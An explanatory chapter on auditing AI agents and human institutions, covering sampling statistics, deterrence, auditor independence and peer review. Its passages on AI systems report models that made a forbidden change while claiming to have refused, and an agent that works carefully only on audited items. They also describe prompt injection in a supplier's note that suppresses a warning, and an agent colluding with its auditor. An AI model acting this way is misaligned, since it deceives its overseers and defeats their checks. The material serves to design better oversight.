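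## Auditing a sample of finished work

The invoice company's log records what happened to every payment, but auditing all 10,000 each month would cost as much as reviewing them all before they go out. An auditor can instead examine a few hundred and draw conclusions about the rest, as long as the sample is random.

### How many payments to check

If a share p of payments is wrong, a randomly chosen payment is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

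P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The agent gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong, or 1%. If the clerk reviews the riskiest 1,000 payments and catches 48 of the errors, 52 wrong payments still go out, or 0.52% of the total.

| Share of payments wrong | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance | Cost of the larger sample at $4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | $1,196 |
| 0.52% | 133 | 575 | $2,300 |
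| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | $11,980 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of payments, so 299 checks are enough whether the company makes 10,000 payments a month or 10 million. The sample can be somewhat smaller when it covers a large part of the total. With ten wrong payments among 10,000, about 2,590 checks are enough instead of 2,995.

If failures are common, a small random sample of finished work will probably include one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question AI developers' staff about work that AI largely did for them, to see whether anyone understands it. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would fail.

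*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which describes a way of auditing AI research agents, applies the same formula to repeated runs. Its audits used 96 runs, enough to have a 99% chance of seeing an event at least once if it happens in 5% of runs. An event that happens in 1% of runs would have a 38% chance of never appearing.

An auditor who finds only one failure can't estimate the failure rate precisely. If one of 299 sampled payments is wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.9%.

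### What a clean sample means

Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for a large sample is close to

p = 3/n

If the company audits 300 payments and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. But a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 wrong payments and $30,000 in losses a month.

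The rule is even less reassuring about rare disasters. If the agent sends $500,000 to a fraudster one month, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including that payment. Even if it does, the money will be gone by the time of the audit, so auditing can't replace the hold on large payments.

### When the auditor misses errors

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong payment. If the auditor catches only a share c of them, the formula becomes

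P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ

If 1% of payments are wrong, an auditor who catches 80% of errors must check 373 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who catches 39%, the rate at which programmers fixed hidden errors in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, must check 767. If an auditor who catches a fraction c of errors finds none in n payments, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/(cn). So if the weaker auditor finds no errors in 300 payments, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 2.6%.

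Tax audits suggest that auditors can miss much of what they are looking for. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS then corrects for what its examiners missed, which raises the estimate for individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. On those figures, the examiners found about half of the unreported tax. The correction is an estimate, and GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why its examiners miss so much.

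A larger sample doesn't help with errors that the auditor's method can't detect. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on 20 office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board to approve a change. Models from one family made the change but said they had refused, so an auditor who read only the conversation would have marked those runs as safe.

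The auditor also has to report what they find. Ghanem and Al-Bander model the chance that an audit exposes a fault as the product of three numbers: the chance that the auditor reports it, the chance that the auditor catches it after the first party missed it, and a factor for whether the evidence is adequate. They set the reporting chance at 60% for the least independent auditors who get any credit, and at 100% for the most independent. Both values are assumptions. At 60%, an auditor who catches half of the errors exposes only 30% of them, and would need to check 998 payments instead of 299.

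### Random and risk-based samples

Most payments in a random sample are correct, so auditors often check the riskiest ones instead. The IRS does both. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes random audits of about 15,000 tax returns a year, alongside audits of returns selected by a risk score. The random audits also supply training data for the risk score.

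Suppose the invoice company can afford 300 audits a month. After the clerk's review, the riskiest 1,000 payments still contain 12 errors and the other 9,000 contain 40. With an auditor who catches everything, the choices compare as follows:

| Sample | Wrong payments found, on average | Chance of finding any of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random from all payments | 1.6 | 70% |
| 300 from the riskiest 1,000 | 3.6 | 0% |
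| 200 from the riskiest 1,000, 100 from the rest | 2.8 | 36% |

The risk-based sample finds the most errors, but the company can't tell from it that most errors are outside the sample. If the company used it to estimate its overall error rate, it would get 1.2% instead of 0.52%.

A mixed sample can give an unbiased estimate if chance decides the selection within each group and the company weights the results. If the sample included payment i with probability πᵢ, the estimated number of wrong payments is

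estimated total = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the wrong payments found

Each error from the riskiest group then counts as 5 payments (1,000 ÷ 200), and each error from the rest counts as 90 (9,000 ÷ 100). On average this gives the right total, 52. But a single error from the larger group moves a month's estimate by 90, so the company should combine several months before drawing conclusions.

Henderson and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off on IRS data from 2006 to 2014. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of total underpayment. Choosing even a small share of the returns at random greatly reduced the bias. Their method, which weights a risk-based random sample much as described above, removed the bias and raised about as much revenue, but its estimates varied more.

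Risk scores also go out of date. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that the IRS was checking claims for refundable tax credits using some scores it had not updated since 2001. An agent's risks could change much faster, because a new model may stop misreading handwritten bills and start mishandling foreign currencies. Without some random audits, the company would keep checking handwritten bills and might miss the currency errors.

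Nobody should know in advance which payments the auditor will choose. If the company always audits payments above $5,000, a dishonest supplier can send two bills for $4,900. An agent that can read the audit list could work carefully only on the payments listed. In the proposal for comprehension audits, auditors prepare without telling the staff involved, then hold the meeting before anyone has time to study work they never understood.

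The selection process also needs checking. TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, confirmed that the IRS had set its selection process for two years of random audits before the returns arrived, and that the software contained no code to single out particular taxpayers. The invoice company could set its sampling rule in advance and draw the sample of payments after the month ends, using software that the agent can't read or change.

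### When cheating pays

Audits may also prevent failures by making people afraid of getting caught. This idea underlies Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an economic analysis that doesn't assume people will obey the law.

Suppose a supplier gains g by padding a bill. The company audits a share y of bills, the auditor notices padding with probability λ, and the penalty is F. A supplier who cares only about money will pad the bill if

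g > yλF

If padding a bill gains a supplier $500 and getting caught would cost it $20,000 in lost business, the company needs at least a 2.5% chance of catching a padded bill to deter padding. Auditing 3% of bills with an auditor who notices 80% of padding gives a 2.4% chance, which is slightly too low. Auditing 3.2% would be enough.

The company might be tempted to cut its audits once they stop finding anything. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which the inspector also weighs the cost of each inspection, k, against the reward for catching someone, r. As *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains, there is no stable outcome in which either side always does the same thing. If nobody cheats, inspecting is a waste of money, but if nobody inspects, cheating pays. With an inspector who never misses, the two sides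 balance when

share who cheat = k/r

share inspected = g/F

The penalty doesn't affect how many people cheat. When the penalty rises, the inspector inspects less often, and cheating returns to its old level. If an audit costs $4 and catching a padded bill is worth $400, suppliers pad 1% of bills whatever the penalty. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) extends the game to inspectors who sometimes miss violations.

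The company can avoid this result by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even after a run of clean audits. A higher penalty then reduces the incentive to cheat.

### Olken's experiment in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether the threat of an audit reduces theft. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants, typically worth about $8,800. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some districts and told their 283 villages that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting. The villages learned this after receiving their grants but before construction began.

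To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some material always disappears during construction, his team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

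| Spending measured | Missing with a 4% audit chance | Missing with a certain audit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | 0.058 |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | 0.034 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if audits had no effect. In one alternative analysis, the effect on the road alone fell from 8.5 to 4.8 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on the broader measure stayed at 9.0 points. Audits probably reduced theft, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

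The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing, perhaps because an audit rarely led to punishment. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and seldom proved theft. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimated share of missing money fell to about 6%.

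Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of favouritism, though the project heads may simply have wanted workers they could trust.

The audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he didn't test this.

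Two studies of Brazilian local government also found that audits deter corruption. In *Audit risk and rent extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) report that raising the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption by about 10 percentage points. They found no effect on the quality of basic health services. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mostly because officials came to fear legal and other consequences besides losing votes.

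Audits may also discourage other people from checking. Olken had invited more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending, which made little difference overall. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on his experiment, found that villagers' participation reduced losses only where there was no audit. The invoice company's clerk might likewise check payments less carefully after learning that an auditor will look at them later.

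### Deterrence and AI agents

Unlike the Indonesian officials, an AI agent has no job, money or reputation to lose in the ordinary sense. Telling it that an auditor may check its work might change what it does, but the operator would have to test this and shouldn't rely on it.

Penalties can still deter suppliers and the companies that provide agents. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes letting customers spot-check the computations that an AI provider runs for them. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, checking ten blocks at random has about a 65% chance of exposing it. Three rounds of checks would raise the chance to about 96%, which could well deter a provider with a reputation to protect.

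Audits could also make the clerk more careful. *Comprehension Audits* cites an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

An audit finding about an agent matters only if somebody acts on it by correcting the payment, changing the instructions or software, retraining the model or withdrawing the agent. Recovering individual payments doesn't justify the cost of auditing, because the company's 300 random audits cost $1,200 a month and find about 1.6 wrong payments, which would return roughly $470 if it recovered all the money. Fixing a recurring fault is worth much more. If one fault causes 20 of the wrong payments each month, it costs $6,000 a month until someone fixes it. The sample has a 46% chance of including at least one of those 20 payments in one month and an 84% chance over three months.

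Copies of an agent share many of their faults, which makes those faults easier to find. An auditor has to sample the work of each of a hundred clerks, because each has their own bad habits, but can draw a single sample from all the payments made by a hundred copies of one agent. An operator whose agents make 10 million payments a month needs to check only 299 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1%. But a shared fault is also far more expensive. If the operator waits until the end of the month to look, the agents will have made 100,000 wrong payments, costing $30 million at $300 each.

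But a shared fault may not appear on every run. Khurdi ran each task at least eight times per model, and no model did damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development tests, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage in only one of the 20 tasks, on 5 of its 32 runs of that task. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs of the task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage. The models ran at a setting that makes their choices partly random, as deployed agents often do.

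### After a finding

Suppose the auditor finds that the agent read a European-style bill for €1.250 as €1.25. The company corrects the payment and searches the log for other bills in the same format. If there are 140, it should check all of them, because a targeted search will find related errors much faster than another random sample.

The auditor should also give the original bill to the same version of the agent about 20 times in a test copy of the system, because one correct answer wouldn't show that the fault was gone. If the agent misreads the bill in 3 runs out of 20, the company knows that the fault is intermittent and that correct payments to the same supplier don't rule it out.

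The company can then check a wider random sample for other problems with the agent. If the first 300 payments contained one error and 600 new ones contain two more, the plausible range for the overall error rate narrows to between about 0.07% and 1%. The company should analyse the targeted search separately, since adding those 140 bills to the random sample would make errors look more common than they are.

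The hardest decision is whether to pause the agent. The company could pause it when the month's random sample of 300 payments contains five or more wrong ones. At the usual error rate of 0.52%, that would happen in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, it would happen in about 95%. The company can't pause the agent after every wrong payment, because at the usual rate the sample will contain at least one in about 80% of months. These figures assume the auditor catches every error, so the company would need a lower threshold if the auditor missed some.

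Some findings should trigger a pause on their own, such as evidence that the agent marked bills as matched without comparing them. The company should set these rules before the first audit, since a manager with a backlog of unpaid bills will always have a reason to keep the agent running. The company can also limit a pause to the affected work. The clerk can properly check about 1,000 payments a month, so the company could send the clerk all European bills but not all 10,000 payments.

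*Comprehension Audits* proposes similar rules for AI developers, though nobody has tested them. After a failed audit, the developer would pause every release that depends on the audited work, and an executive would have a deadline for fixing the problem. Repeated failures would force the team to withdraw affected releases and would suspend its authority to make new ones. The restrictions would stay in place during an appeal, and work would also stop if the audit meeting didn't happen on time. The invoice company could adopt that last rule by treating a payment with a missing bill as wrong until someone produces the bill, so that losing a document wouldn't be an easy way to pass an audit.

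Before restarting the agent on European bills, the company should test the repair on a sample of only those bills, since a random sample of 300 payments might include just four of them. If the agent used to misread 5% of them, 59 correct readings in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate is now below 5%. The rate could still be 3%, so the clerk should keep checking some of these bills after the agent restarts.

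## Keeping auditors independent

Suppose the finance manager who installed the invoice agent also hires its auditor, sets the fee and receives the report. A report that lists many wrong payments would embarrass the manager, who can hire someone else next year. The auditor may be able to keep the job without lying, just by accepting a weak explanation now and then.

Much of the auditing business has the same conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in audit markets from company accounts to food safety, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor and gets the report.

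### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron, a Houston energy company, kept large debts out of its accounts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting, so an unfavourable opinion could have cost it $52 million a year. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the scandal broke, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

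Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricts the other services an auditor can sell to its audit clients, and it requires a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. But the audited company still pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the Act.

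### What a deficiency means

Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients. The usual measure of their performance is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. In one example from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units.

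A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's own books.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

| Inspection year | Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | BDO | Grant Thornton |
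|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters. Inspectors faulted a much larger share of brokerage firm audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These percentages overstate how common deficiencies are if the inspectors are good at choosing risky audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025, they chose 48 for their risk and only 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among the 48, but a firm with deficiencies in 22% of its audits would still have a 5% chance of having none in a random sample of 12.

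The drop to 8% may also overstate how much audits improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment for the fall in its own rate from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a combined rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can contest draft findings in private, and the Big Four's reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before they all had the same date.

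The post describes this as speculation, and the PCAOB warns that it inspects a different mix of audits each year. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditors got better or their inspector got more lenient. Adding an inspector above the auditor means that the inspector must be kept independent instead, which is just as hard.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the dirtier factories must have an auditor measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the regulator. The factories hired the auditors themselves and typically paid about $480 a year. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were presumably inventing the readings.

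The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from $700 to $1,050.

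Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning those auditors that this could happen. The results for particulates, a kind of air pollution, show what the auditors had been doing:

| System | Auditors' readings just below the legal limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

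"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though the table shows that many auditors still misreported some readings.

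Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered and that the experiment hadn't simply attracted more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because other samples from the same factories were also very high.

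The experiment doesn't show which part of the reform made it effective. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the parts probably depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated them, and auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency if factories chose whom to hire.

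The invoice company could copy most of this. The owner, not the finance manager, would choose the auditor and fix the fee in advance, and someone else would repeat 60 of the 300 monthly checks for $240. But repeat checks would expose a dishonest auditor more slowly here than in Gujarat. More than 40% of the repeat readings there exceeded the limit, so they soon contradicted an auditor who falsely reported readings below it. Only 0.52% of the company's payments are wrong, so if the auditor marked everything correct without looking, 60 repeat checks would have a 27% chance of exposing it in any one month, and 85% over six months.

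### Grading an audit of an AI agent

An AI auditor can lack independence even when nobody has a financial motive to please anyone. It may run on the same model as the agent, or rely on logs that the operator could have rewritten. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What auditor and agent share (S) | Who could have altered the evidence (E) |
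|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team under the same management | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the agent's provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody without detection, once the record is in a signed and witnessed log |
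| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Nobody without detection, even while the record is being made |

The top grade for evidence requires special hardware that proves which program produced each record. If a company won't disclose which model its agent uses, the audit can score at most 1 for shared components.

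The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get grade 0 if it used the agent's own model to review the agent's own account of its work, because someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weak point.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scales to a purchasing agent much like the invoice company's. In their internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent with the same tools and from the same model family to recheck the first agent's work from the provider's logs. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its grade is 0. In their external audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and fixed matching rules, and special hardware protects the records. This audit scores 2, 3 and 3, so its grade is 2.

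They then calculate how often each audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed:

| Fault | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice carries altered payee details | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 77.3% |

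Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these rates from assumed values, not measurements. For the internal audit, they assume that 90% of the first agent's misses have a cause that the second agent shares, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of them. With the 60% reporting rate they assume for an internal team, 5.9% are both caught and reported. Other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. The external audit's rate drops from 77.3% to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about how different the auditor's models are.

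The zeros depend on the assumption that the last two faults leave no trace in logs that the operator can rewrite. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would find on their own, so an internal auditor who opened the original bills could do far better than 5.9%.

Two other cases are more useful to someone with a limited budget. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident logs finds 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with independent tools and fully protected records finds 51.6% of the faults it is worst at finding. If the assumptions behind these figures are roughly right, a company should give its auditors independent tools before it pays for an outside firm.

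That internal team still gets only grade 1 because it answers to the same management as the agent's operators. An audit that scores 2 on every scale gets a higher grade but finds less in the model, 45.8% at worst. The lowest grade is a good warning sign but a poor way to rank audits, so an audit report should give all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

The cheapest way for the invoice company to score high on shared components is to have a person check bills by hand against the original records, since that person shares no model or tools with the agent.

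### Who audits AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

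A few small organisations, mainly nonprofits, have done most of the auditing so far. They used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo is one of the evaluators that would get this access, but its argument about timing seems right.

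Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
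| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it gives assessors less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

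Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. The account comes from Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

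Companies keep some control over what the public learns, too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but this arrangement could let them hold back embarrassing facts.

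Nobody has settled who should pay for independent audits. The Decoder reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits of AI companies, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, partly from employees of those companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many evaluators share staff, board members and funders with one another and with the industry. For instance, a board member of the evaluator METR was previously a founding advisor at Transluce, another evaluator. Many of the funders belong to effective altruism, a charitable movement, part of which focuses on the danger that AI could destroy humanity. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for these ties.

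Money from the AI industry might soften an evaluator's findings, while money from people who already consider AI dangerous might make the findings harsher. When three evaluators with overlapping boards agree, they may not be giving three independent opinions, though the overlap doesn't prove that any finding is wrong.

### Which standards apply

The best-developed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers. It defines four assurance levels. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, while level 4 would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of the most advanced AI, with the leading developers reaching level 2 soon. It also calls for credible oversight of the auditors.

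Binding rules are only starting to arrive, and Congress has yet to pass any of the proposed federal audit requirements, according to Tam, in *United States*. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describe the main state laws:

| Rule | Must anyone have an audit? | Rules for the auditor | Start |
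|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year, for AI developers with revenue above $500 million that train very large models | Independent third party | January 2028 |
| California | No, though an audit can reduce legal liability | Must register, have no conflicting interests and never assess its own work | January 2029, with some deadlines brought forward |
| ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard | No | Impartiality, for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI | 2025 |

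California also bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audited matter while working for the client in the previous 12 months. That would stop an engineer from leaving an AI company in March and auditing their own project in June.

These rules mostly cover who controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the ISO standard doesn't address shared models or altered evidence, and they find the same gap in the UK government's September 2026 guidance on AI risk. The guidance suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team". A department could follow that suggestion and still have testers who use the same model as the agent they are testing and rely on logs that the department's own staff can edit.

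None of these laws would require the invoice company to audit its agent. An audit of the company that built the model wouldn't be enough, because it can't show whether the invoice company gave the agent too much access to its bank.

### When audits become rituals

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without telling them much. Auditors tend to check whether an organisation has a system for checking its work, not the work itself. The organisation learns to produce the paperwork auditors want, and when a scandal breaks anyway, people call for more audits.

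Gujarat's old system for auditing factories had strict rules. Auditors needed certificates, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow them up, but they lost the case.

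The newer schemes are open to the same criticism. PCAOB inspectors judge audit files, so a firm might lower its deficiency rate partly by documenting its work better. Under the White House accord, external auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, but a control can do so and still miss the important failures. In Illinois, developers write the safety frameworks they must follow, so a developer that promises little may pass its audit more easily.

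But the Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that audits can do more than this. Pollution fell even though the reformed audits kept the same forms and schedule of visits. The auditors now knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and the factories knew that the regulator punished bad results. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories. Olken's road audits in Indonesia also reduced theft, even though they mostly found procedural problems. A paperwork audit can apparently change behaviour if people expect someone to also inspect what the paperwork describes.

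The invoice company's auditor should therefore do more than confirm that the clerk signed the right forms. Each month the auditor could write directly to 20 suppliers, ask what they delivered and were paid, and compare their answers with the books. The owner should also keep a list of what changed after each audit. At the usual error rate, 300 random checks a month should include about 37 wrong payments over two years. Even an auditor who catches only 39% of errors should find about 15 of them. If two years of reports list no wrong payments, the owner should investigate the audit before trusting the agent with larger payments.

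## Peer review in science and among AI agents

Anyone who can read a bill and a bank statement can audit the invoice company's payments. Other work is harder to judge. If an agent proves a theorem or analyses a drug trial, perhaps only people who do the same kind of work can tell whether it did so correctly.

In scientific peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who look for weaknesses and recommend whether to publish it. They know where this kind of work tends to go wrong, which a manager or an outside auditor may not. They also have a reputation in the same field, and an author they criticise this month may review one of their papers next month. This can keep reviewers fair, but it can also lead them to go easy on a friend or punish a rival.

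Reviewers usually have less access than a good auditor. They see what the authors chose to write and can't demand the laboratory's records.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

The BMJ, a British medical journal, has twice planted errors in papers to see how many its reviewers would find. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers' concern for their reputation may therefore do less to make them careful than an editor would hope.

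Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave BMJ reviewers three altered reports of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says there were 607 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives the number who examined each paper.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
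| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major and 5 minor per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 of the major ones (29% to 33%) |

These figures probably make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who notices that a trial assigned patients unfairly already has enough reason to reject the paper, and may not list the other eight problems.

Journals also use several reviewers. If three reviewers each found 29% of the major errors independently, together they would find about 64%. But reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, so the real figure is probably lower.

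Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate is imprecise. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training. Reviewers also miss problems in ordinary papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

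### Replication and correction

Even a perfect reviewer can't tell from a manuscript whether a result was a fluke. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ideas and wrongly support 5% of the false ones. They will publish 80 true results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the published results are wrong even though every experiment was sound.

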